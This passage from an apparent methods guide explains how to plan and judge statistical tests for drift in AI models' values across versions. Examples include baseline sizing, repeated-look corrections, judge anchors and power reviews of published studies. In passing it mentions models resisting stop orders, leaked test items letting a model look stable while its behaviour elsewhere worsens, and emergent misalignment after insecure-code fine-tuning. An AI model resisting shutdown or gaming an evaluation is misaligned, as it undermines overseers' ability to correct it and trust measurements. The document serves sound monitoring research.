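A simple rule gives the best split of a fixed budget. With K₀ baseline replies per item and K in each of m later checks, the part of the variance that comes from chance is proportional to 1/K₀ + 1/K. One more baseline reply lowers this by about 1/K₀². Spreading that reply over the m checks instead lowers it by about 1/(mK²). The split is best when the two gains are equal, which gives

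K₀ = √m × K

For twelve checks, the baseline should have about 3.5 times as many replies as each check. If 52 replies per item can be collected over the year, collecting 16 for the baseline and 3 for each check gives a fifth less chance variance in each comparison with the baseline than collecting 4 for the baseline and 4 for each check.

The analysis must also account for sampling error in the baseline. If the baseline and the check are the same size, treating the baseline as exact raises the false alarm rate for a difference between two averages from 5% to about 17%. The rate can be higher still when replies fall into several categories. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, reports a rate of about 31.5% in an example with five categories.

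Spreading the baseline over several days is safer. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's explanation that a rollout of new serving software made some Claude Opus 4.1 replies worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025. If a tester had collected a whole baseline in those hours, the recovery would have looked like a change in the model. A brief check at a random time each month would have had only about an 8% chance of catching the problem.

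### Sudden steps and steady trends

An update usually causes a sudden step, while accumulated memory or a series of small updates may cause a steady trend. For a trend, a tester can fit a straight line through all the readings. If each reading has an independent error with variance v, the variance of the fitted slope is

Var(slope) = v / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each reading and t̄ is the average date. For T readings one month apart, the sum equals T(T² − 1)/12, so doubling the length of a long series cuts the variance of the slope to about an eighth.

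With a baseline and twelve monthly checks, T is 13 and the sum is 182. Chance alone gives a single run of 700 items a standard error of 1.2 points, so the slope has a standard error of 1.2/√182, or 0.09 points per month. Variation in drift between items raises this to 0.10. The test can therefore detect a trend of about 0.28 points per month, or 3.4 points over the year. Comparing only the last run with the baseline requires a fall of 5 points for detection.

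The best analysis depends on the shape of the change. The table shows the power to detect a 5-point fall by the end of the year, using one planned test at the 5% level.

| Analysis | Steady fall | Step after month 6 | Step just before month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run against the baseline | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fitted line | 99% | over 99% | 44% |
| Months 0–6 against months 7–12 | 96% | over 99% | 24% |
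| Last run against the average of all earlier runs | 56% | 62% | 96% |

A fitted line works well for a yearly review but is slow to show a recent step change. A company that wants a quick warning should compare the latest run with the baseline or with earlier runs, and fit the line as a separate planned test. The table leaves out differences between servers, which can move a whole run's scores up or down, so averaging them out requires more dates rather than more items.

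### What repeated looks cost

If a model never changes, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. When the checks share a baseline of the same size as each check, their errors are correlated and the chance is about 32%. But false alarms then tend to occur together, so a second one can be mistaken for confirmation of the first.

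Continuous monitoring makes false alarms even more likely. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a conventional test at the 5% level after every new observation on streams of scores with no drift. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The simplest correction divides the 5% false-positive rate equally among the checks. With twelve checks, each gets about 0.42%, and the threshold for flagging a shift rises from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. Detecting a 5-point shift with 80% power then takes about 1,220 items instead of 700. If the company keeps its 700 items, the smallest shift it can detect with the same power rises to 6.6 points.

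Error spending is more flexible because the tester can divide the 5% unequally, as long as the rule for dividing it doesn't depend on the scores. For example, the company could reserve 2.5% for the first check after an announced update and divide the rest among the other eleven. With 700 items, it could then detect a shift of 5.5 points in that check and 7.0 points in the others.

Error spending requires fewer extra items when every look tests the same comparison on accumulating data. Suppose a company compares two fixed versions and looks at the result after each of twelve equal batches of items. An O'Brien–Fleming schedule, which requires very strong evidence at early looks, raises the maximum number of items by only about 4%. A Pocock schedule, which uses the same threshold at every look, raises it by about a third but makes early stopping easier. The company can't count on these smaller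 increases for monthly drift checks, because a model may change after most of the data have been collected.

Anytime-valid tests let the tester check the results as often as they like, without planning how many times. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose the company compares one reply per item from each of two versions, and starts with an imaginary $1. Each time an item's score changes between versions, the company bets 21% of its current money that the change was from aligned to not aligned. Without drift, changes in either direction are equally likely, as in McNemar's test, so each bet is fair and the chance that the money ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. To make the test two-sided, the company bets a second $1 in the same way on changes in the other direction. If it reports drift when either sum reaches $40, the total false alarm rate is at most 5%.

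Statisticians call the running total an e-process. Under the general rule in *CELEUS* (2026), the tester rejects the assumption of no effect when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate. A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals, which remain valid no matter when the tester stops (*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

In the running example, the betting test needs up to about 1,000 items for 80% power, compared with 740 for McNemar's test. However, it can stop early, and half of all tests would detect the fall by about item 570. The 21% stake suits a 5-point fall, and the test would be slower to detect a fall of another size.

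Anytime-valid tests don't correct for noise in the baseline. If a stored baseline is 1 point too high, a test that keeps comparing new replies with it will eventually flag drift in a model that never changed. To avoid this, the tester can collect fresh replies from both the old and new versions, or ignore shifts smaller than a set margin. Li's product-quality monitor allows a margin of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for baseline noise.

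Some statisticians reject this approach to repeated looks. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, objects that the false alarm rate depends on how many looks the tester intended and doesn't give the probability that a conclusion is wrong. A Bayesian tester instead updates the probability of drift at each look, without adjusting for the number of looks. This probability is more useful, but it depends on how common the tester assumed drift to be. A company that must limit false alarms to a known number per year still needs to check how often its rule would produce them.

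### What must stay the same

A difference in results between two dates could come from anything that changed between them. The tester should therefore keep the items, template, system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, scoring rules and the software that sends the requests fixed. If the tester plans to change any of these, they should run the same model under the old and new conditions in the same week.

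The judge is harder to keep constant when it is also a model behind an API. Li addresses this with anchors, which are saved items with fixed human scores. The current judge rescores them regularly, and any change in the gap between its scores and the human scores must come from the judge. Replacing one Gemini judge with another raised average scores for the same replies by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

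A monitoring plan needs enough anchors, rescored often enough, to detect a change in the judge before the main test reports it as drift. In one of Li's experiments, only the judge changed, and its scores fell by about 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every 5 items, it never made that error.

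For a value battery, a sample of saved replies from the earlier model version can serve as anchors. If the judge changes, the tester should rescore the saved replies from every earlier check with the new judge, so that the same judge scores the whole series.

### Facchini's three audits

Facchini ran the investment audit three times, on September 14 in both 2025 and 2026 and again five weeks later, for a total of 248,400 calls over 13 months. Only gpt-4.1 was available on all three dates. In 2025 it invested an average of €16,950 more in founders from elite universities than in others, and a year later the gap was €12,966. Measured in standard deviations, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 and was 0.38 at the third audit.

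If every call counts as independent, the 95% interval for the one-year change runs from −0.17 to −0.03, but the change is not significant when the 36 founder names are the unit of analysis. The smallest change in this premium that the audit could detect with 80% power was 0.18, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true change of 0.10.

The five-week repeat gives a rough idea of how much a model varies from run to run. Over those five weeks, gpt-4.1's elite premium hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the one-year fall was ordinary variation. But its preference for female founders changed as much in the five weeks as in the previous year.

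Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a significant change even with names as the unit of analysis. The premium of gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Each model had only one repeat, so Facchini could not separate real changes from normal variation between runs. Spreading each date's calls over several days, in random order, would have measured that variation without adding any calls.

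### What to store before a version disappears

A year after Facchini's first audit, providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, the provider stated six months but gave three.

A tester should therefore save a full reference set while the old version is still in normal use:

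- Every prompt exactly as sent, including the system prompt and template, so that the tester can later rule out a change in the prompts, as Facchini did.
- The complete replies, not just the scores.
- The date, the settings, the model name requested and the name the server returned, with a server fingerprint if the provider supplies one. Facchini didn't save the returned name in 2025 and so could not fully confirm which model had answered.
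- The judge's name, instructions and scores, and the code that extracts and scores answers.
- Many replies per item, since this set may be the baseline for years.
- Replies to reserve items that the tester hasn't used yet, since nobody can collect them later.

### Frozen items or fresh ones

Asking the same items at every check keeps the comparison paired. With the earlier battery of 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and 20 replies per item from each version, the difference between versions has a standard error of 0.8 points if the model hasn't changed. Drawing 100 fresh items for the later check would raise the standard error to 2.9 points.

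The danger of a frozen battery is that its items can leak into training, either because someone publishes them or because a provider trains on the prompts it receives. A later version of the model may then give the intended answers to those items while its behavior elsewhere gets worse, and the battery will show no drift.

Fresh items don't have to reduce precision. If the old version is still available, both versions can answer the new items, which keeps the comparison paired. The reserve items provide the same protection after the old version is gone, if the tester kept them private and the provider didn't train on the original requests. A sensible plan is to keep most of the battery frozen and use some reserve items at each major update.

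A difference in drift between frozen and reserve items would suggest leakage, but only a large difference is detectable. In the running example, with 700 items split equally between the two groups, the smallest detectable difference is about 10 points.

### LiveNerf and regression to the mean

LiveNerf is a small independent project that checks one model every day, though it measures capability rather than values. The project screened 2,336 questions by asking Claude Opus 5.5 each one four times (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). For about 97% of them, the model was right all four times or wrong all four times. The project kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right, to make small changes easier to detect.

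| Period | Accuracy | Change from baseline ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | Baseline |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

Neither change is significant. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the minimum detectable effect is about 5 points for a test at the 5% significance level. NinjaHawk gives 6.6 points, mostly because LiveNerf requires 99% confidence. A 5-point fall on this panel would lower accuracy on the original 2,336 questions by only about 0.2 points if the other questions didn't change.

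The accuracy score did not clearly detect deliberate changes to the model. Switching to low reasoning effort lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, but shortened the output by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 changed accuracy by −3.8 ± 6.3 points and shortened the output by about 23%. Recording output length takes no extra effort and can reveal that something has changed, although it doesn't show whether the model's values have.

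The screening also favored faulty questions. A review of 80 selected questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. LiveNerf kept the panel unchanged and checked separately how much these questions affected the result. Evenly split items in a value battery are also at risk of being faulty, so it is better to review them before collecting the baseline.

Screening also causes regression to the mean. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 99% of the time. In four attempts, about 39 of the questions will get both right and wrong answers by chance. Those 39 will have an average screening score of about 75%, but when the model answers them again, it will get about 99% right. A tester who used the screening scores as the baseline would see a rise of 24 points in a model that hadn't changed.

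LiveNerf avoided this error by collecting new answers on days 1 to 10 and using those as its baseline. The company should likewise choose the items for its value battery with one set of replies and measure the baseline with another. If it keeps the items on which the model most often resisted stop orders and uses the same replies as the baseline, some items will be there only by chance, and the model will seem more compliant at the next check.

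## How well powered published comparisons have been

Regression to the mean affects whole studies as well as single items. Comparisons that reach significance usually do so partly by chance, so on average they overstate the change. They overstate it most when power is low, and few published studies of drift report their power.

### What low power does to the record

Suppose many teams each test a model whose aligned rate has truly fallen by 3 points, and each test has a standard error of 3 points. An estimated change must be at least 5.9 points from zero to be significant, and only 17% of estimates are. The significant estimates average about 7.5 points, or 2.5 times the true fall. The other 83% of teams report no significant drift. Someone who reads all the reports may wrongly conclude that a few models drifted a lot and most didn't drift.

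The factor of 2.5 follows from the shape of the bell curve. If the true drift is D standard errors, the readings beyond the threshold average

D + φ(1.96 − D) / P(Z > 1.96 − D)

standard errors. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and P is the share of the curve beyond that point. For D = 1, this is 1 + 0.252/0.169, or about 2.5. The table also includes the few significant readings that point the wrong way.

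| True drift (standard error 3 points) | Power | Average size of a significant reading | Exaggeration | Significant readings with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 8% | 7.2 points | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 3 points | 17% | 7.5 points | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 6 points | 52% | 8.3 points | 1.4 times | almost none |
| 8.4 points | 80% | 9.5 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

The average significant reading hardly changes from row to row, although the true drift is more than five times as large in the last row as in the first. A significant result from a noisy test is therefore weak evidence about the size of a drift. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call a significant reading that exaggerates the effect a Type-M error (for magnitude) and one in the wrong direction a Type-S error (for sign).

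Low power also makes a significant result less likely to reflect real drift. If 10 updates in 100 contain a 3-point drift, tests with 17% power will detect about 2 of them and raise 4 or 5 false alarms, so most alarms will be false.

### When a study finds no drift

A test with a standard error of 3 points can easily miss a fall of 5 points. An equivalence bound shows how large a drift the result can't rule out. It is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval of the measured shift. If the measured fall is 1 point, the interval is −1 ± 1.645 × 3, which runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 3.9, so the equivalence bound is ±5.9 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because showing that the drift lies within the range takes two one-sided tests, one for each end, each at the 5% level.

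Showing that a model hasn't drifted takes at least as many items as detecting a drift of the same size. Suppose the true drift is zero and the tester wants an 80% chance that the whole 90% interval will lie within ±B. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the reading, and 80% of readings lie within 1.28 standard errors of zero. So B must be 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93 standard errors, and

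n = 8.56 × s² / B²

In the running example, with one reply per item and no true drift, s² is about 0.20. The company needs about 690 items to show that its model is within 5 points of the old version. With its existing 100 items, the bound would be at least ±7.4 points, even if the measured drift were zero.

The number of items needed grows quickly if the model has drifted a little. With a true fall of 1 point on every item, the company needs about 810 items for an 80% chance of staying within ±5 points, and with a fall of 2 points it needs about 1,370.

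The tester should choose the acceptable range before seeing the data, because almost any result looks reassuring if the range is wide enough. Kaplan treated ±5 points as "no effect" when planning the drift study but says this limit wasn't fixed before the measurements. Kaplan's paper reports a bound for each null result, so readers can apply a stricter limit.

Some researchers respond to a null result by calculating the power their test would have had if the true effect equaled the observed one. This adds nothing, because the answer depends only on how many standard errors the reading is from zero, which the p-value already shows. A reading exactly at the threshold always gives about 50% power, and a non-significant reading always gives less. Consider two tests:

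- One measures a fall of 3 points with a standard error of 3. The power calculated from the observed effect is 17%, and the equivalence bound is ±7.9 points.
- The other measures a fall of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.5. The power calculated from the observed effect is again 17%, but the equivalence bound is ±1.3 points.

The second test is six times as precise and nearly conclusive, but the power calculation gives the same result for both. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating power from the observed shift. Calculating a minimum detectable effect after a study is fine because it uses the standard error, not the observed shift.

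### Evidence from language-processing tests

The best-known estimate of power in this field, by Card and colleagues, predates chatbots. It covers GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests used to rank models around 2019. Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. They also used the answers of ten strong models to measure how often two good models get the same questions right. From these data they predicted the size of a typical improvement and the smallest difference each test could detect with 80% power.

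On the three smallest tests, the detectable difference was well above the improvements that papers had claimed. On MRPC, which has 1,725 items asking whether two sentences mean the same thing, the detectable difference was 1.6 percentage points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6. On WNLI, which has 147 items, it was 5.3 points, while the average claim was 1.7. Larger tests did better, but overall Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from adequately powered comparisons.

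One survey of human ratings is relevant to drift tests with open answers. It examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, all using rating scales. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with realistic variation among items and raters, 100 items with three raters each could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the scale or more. Even with less noisy raters, this design could not reliably detect a difference of a twentieth of the scale. A third of the comparisons didn't state how many ratings each item received, which makes their power hard to calculate.

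### Benchmarks since then

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

This figure includes papers that only gave an error bar, although people often quote it as the share that ran a statistical test. It is also approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the review's questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). Without an error bar, readers can't tell a real difference from noise unless they do the calculation themselves. But a missing error bar doesn't mean that power was low, since some of these benchmarks have thousands of questions.

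The same review raises doubts about what such a calculation would mean. The usual standard error treats items as a random sample from a wider pool, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. A larger sample also doesn't help if the items measure the wrong thing. This problem may apply to the alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, which Bean and colleagues note often measure concepts with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness.

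Error bars are also misleading if they leave out important sources of noise. The intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which reflect only the variation between repeated runs, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's intervals include more sources of noise and separate none of the pairs.

The benchmark may still distinguish strong models from weak ones, since neighbors on a leaderboard are the pairs most likely to have similar scores. But successive versions of one model often have similar scores too, so a drift test with the same kind of error bar could easily show a change that wouldn't appear on other tasks.

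Messing lists other benchmarks with the same problem. MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test agents on machine-learning research, report only the variation between repeated runs. SWE-bench reports no interval. In its system cards, OpenAI computes intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and it acknowledges that this can make them too narrow.

Even a correct error bar is easy to misread. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that AI companies' charts usually show one standard error on each side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true score. When the one-standard-error bars of two independent scores just touch, a gap that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the true scores were equal, compared with about 0.6% for 95% intervals. Neither kind of bar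 helps much with a paired comparison, because two versions' separate intervals can overlap heavily even when the item-by-item differences clearly show a drift.

### Studies of values and behavior

Studies of how models' behavior changes differ greatly in the smallest change they could detect. The table gives each study's number of independent units, which is usually much smaller than its number of replies. Except for Kaplan's figures and the investment audit's, the detectable changes are calculated here from each study's design or published results, using 80% power and a two-sided 5% test.

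| Study | Independent units | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent-misalignment evaluation | 8 questions | About 1.2 standard deviations of the change across questions |
| Kirgis and colleagues, delusion-feeding | 14 scenarios | About 0.8 standard deviations of the change across scenarios |
| Kaplan, self-interest | 30 items | 3 to 11 points |
| Facchini's investment audit, elite premium | 36 founder names | 0.18 standard deviations |
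| Fan and colleagues, one benchmark and one new generation | 200 items | 8 to 13 points |
| Chen and colleagues, counting happy numbers | 500 questions | 8 points |
| Chen and colleagues, identifying primes | 1,000 questions | 5 to 6 points |

#### Eight questions

The original study of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause, was by Betley and colleagues and used an evaluation with only eight questions. Later studies of open models have often found misaligned replies in fewer than 1% of cases, so a typical question is whether a rate has risen from, say, 0.4% to 0.9%. Kaplan estimates that this takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The usual formula gives the same answer:

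n = 7.85 × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050

If correlated replies triple the variance, as they did in one of Kaplan's own comparisons, the requirement rises to about 12,000.

No number of replies to eight questions can meet this requirement if the claim is about misalignment in general. Suppose the misaligned rate rises by 4 points on one question and stays the same on the other seven. The average rise is 0.5 points and the standard error across questions is also 0.5 points, so the average is exactly 1 standard error from zero, far from significant. A 40-point rise on that question would give the same result, because the standard error grows in proportion to the average.

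Thousands of replies would show that the model now answers that one question differently, which may be alarming enough to act on. But a rise spread evenly over all eight questions would be much stronger evidence of a general change.

#### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Some changes are so large that power is not a concern. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, and from 83.6% to 35.2% on 500 questions that asked it to count the happy numbers in a range.

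Even if pairing does not reduce the standard errors, they are about 2.0 and 2.7 points, so both falls are more than 16 standard errors from zero. About 30 questions would have been enough to detect the first fall with 80% power, and about a dozen would have been enough to detect the second.

However, high power to detect a change doesn't show what has changed. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite, so its accuracy was about 50%. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left that instruction out, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 9 points, from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with 33 points when they included it.

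Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. This is closer to a change in values, though it measures only whether the model answers, not what it would say. They chose tasks to show that large changes can happen, so their results don't show how large a typical change is. They cite ChatLog, a project that tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%. Detecting shifts that small often takes hundreds of items.

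#### Twelve open models

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals. Each benchmark had 200 items and three templates. The average absolute change in score from one generation to the next was 8.0 points. They calculated that chance alone would have produced an average of 2.2 points.

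The 2.2 comes from a simulation that treats every reply as independent, including replies to the same item under different templates. It implies a standard error of about 2.8 points for one model's change on one benchmark, and a minimum detectable effect of about 8 points. If an item's three templates always gave the same result, the 600 replies would carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, raising the standard error to about 4.8 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 13. But both generations answered the same items, which usually reduces the noise. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both issues and don't treat the comparison as a significance test. They didn't keep the answers to individual items, so a paired analysis is no longer possible.

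The overall finding of substantial change is well supported, because even under the pessimistic assumption, chance alone would produce an average change of only about 3.8 points. Many of the individual changes are not well supported. In the published scores, 26 of the 40 changes are below 8 points, and half are below 6. Nine changes of more than 10 points account for over half of the total. A reader can conclude that scores from one generation shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next, but often can't tell whether a particular model changed on a particular benchmark.

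New model generations also bring larger changes than most updates do. Some had more parameters than their predecessors, and most had different training data. Routine updates will probably produce smaller shifts, which a 200-item test would usually fail to detect.

#### Long conversations and moral values

Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, one for each of 14 scenarios under four combinations of model and interface. Human graders assigned 2,240 grades. Turns in one conversation build on each other, so treating the grades as independent would have made the error bars far too narrow. Kirgis and colleagues correctly based their intervals on the variation between conversations.

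That leaves 14 units per condition, enough to reliably detect only changes of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. For a two-sided sign test to be significant, at least 12 of the 14 scenarios would have to change in the same direction. The reversal the study found between August and October 2025 may well be that consistent, but its smaller differences are harder to interpret. Average sycophancy intensity was 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in the chat interface for GPT-4o, and 0.77 and 0.78 for GPT-5. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point out that the study reported no significance test for these differences. Although the GPT-5 scores are nearly identical, concluding that the interfaces are the same would require an equivalence bound.

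The study closest to value drift in the strict sense may be Naser's (2026), which traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan observes that Naser, Chen and colleagues, and Kirgis and colleagues do not report how small a change their studies could detect. Readers therefore can't tell whether a value that appeared stable in these studies really was. By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a related comparison of moral judgments between models, names the "small sample of model responses and questions" as the greatest threat to its findings.

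### Recent papers that report power

Some 2026 papers include a power calculation, but it doesn't always match the final analysis. Klem and Peters planned their comparison of chat interfaces and APIs to detect a difference between 50% and 57%, which requires 796 replies per condition if replies are independent. The replies weren't independent, because both conditions used the same prompts and the chat interface answered each prompt three times. Klem and Peters describe the calculation as an approximate guide, and they then used 1,000 prompts and clustered the analysis by prompt.

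The calculation ignored the reduction in noise from using the same prompts in both conditions, but this simplification did little harm here. For one comparison with rates near 60%, the published interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, and therefore a minimum detectable effect of under 4 points.

The plan also left out the correction for testing several outcomes. Klem and Peters ran 12 tests, covering three kinds of sycophancy in four models, and divided the 5% false alarm rate among the tests. That correction alone increases the required sample by about 75%, as it does for twelve monthly checks. The smallest difference they could reliably detect in that comparison was therefore closer to 5 points, still smaller than the 7 they had planned for.

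The power calculation leaves out a larger uncertainty about whether GPT-4o scored the replies correctly. In a check of 100 replies, GPT-4o labeled 53% as accepting the user's questionable framing of a situation, while the two human annotators labeled 31% and 36% that way. Adding prompts would make the estimate of GPT-4o's acceptance rate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether GPT-4o or the annotators were right.

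Correcting for multiple tests can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. *Memory Canonicalization* tested whether rewriting stored memories makes different models interpret them more consistently. With 176 memories, one measure improved by 0.050 (p = 0.010), but correcting for the six comparisons raises the p-value to 0.06. The published interval implies a standard error of 0.019, so the smallest improvement the study could detect was about 0.05 in a single planned test and about 0.065 after the correction. The paper presents the result as exploratory, which seems right.

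A power calculation should count the same units as the final analysis, not repeated runs, as in the code-review study with 36 tasks.

### When a small study is good enough

A small study can still detect a large drift. A test with a standard error of 3 points has 17% power for a 3-point drift but over 90% for a 10-point drift, so someone who only wants to know whether an update has been disastrous doesn't need 700 items. Card and colleagues' estimate that 46% of comparisons had adequate power also depends on the size of the effect, in this case how large they predicted the improvements should have been. Predicting larger improvements would have given a higher figure.

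Low power also doesn't raise the false alarm rate of a single test planned in advance, which stays at 5%. A surprising result from a small test can be worth following up if researchers use new items and expect a smaller drift.

Pooling small studies can also make smaller drifts detectable. If twelve independent tests of the same kind of update each have a standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.9 points and can detect a drift of 2.4 points. In work that Kaplan summarizes, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned replies in 0.68% of cases, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Telling those rates apart takes roughly 1,600 independent replies in each condition, or fewer than 200 per model in each condition if spread across nine models. Kaplan agrees that small studies can be informative when pooled, but considers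 their individual results mostly too imprecise for judging one change to one model.

Pooling studies works only if researchers publish their tests whether or not the results are significant, since an average of only the significant results would still overstate the effect. The studies also shouldn't all share the same few questions, template or judge. If nine models answer the same eight questions, averaging over the models gives a more precise estimate, but the evidence still covers only eight situations. The pooled result describes the average drift across models, so a company deciding whether to accept an update still needs to test its own model.

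### A checklist for judging a reported drift

Readers can work out much about a comparison's power from its published confidence interval. Suppose a paper reports that a model's aligned rate fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 15. Dividing the interval's 14-point width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 3.6 points. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore about 10 points, which is larger than the reported fall. If the true fall were 5 points, the test would be significant only 29% of the time, and the significant results would average about 9 points. The fall may be real, but 8 points is probably an overestimate.

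For any reported drift, it is worth checking the following:

- **Units.** Count the distinct items or scenarios, ignoring repeated replies and paraphrases. If items share a scenario or source, count those instead.
- **Error bars.** Find out whether they show one standard error or a 95% interval, and whether they reflect the choice of items or only repeated runs. The interval that matters is the one for the difference between versions.
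- **Detectable change.** Multiply the standard error of the difference by 2.8 and compare the result with the smallest drift that would matter in use.
- **A significant result.** If the estimate is close to the threshold for significance, assume that the true drift is smaller, and look for a repeat with new items.
- **A finding of no drift.** Work out the equivalence bound. Without an interval or a standard error, "no significant change" says very little.
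- **Number of tests.** Count every value, model, date and setting that the researchers compared, and check whether they corrected for them. A value that they singled out because it moved most needs a fresh test.
- **Power calculation.** Check that the researchers chose the target size before seeing the result, and that the calculation counts the same units as the analysis.
- **Unchanged conditions.** Check that both versions had the same template, settings and judge, and look for a null test on an unchanged model.
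- **Scope.** Compare the claim with the items. A precise result from one template, or from eight questions, may hold only for those.
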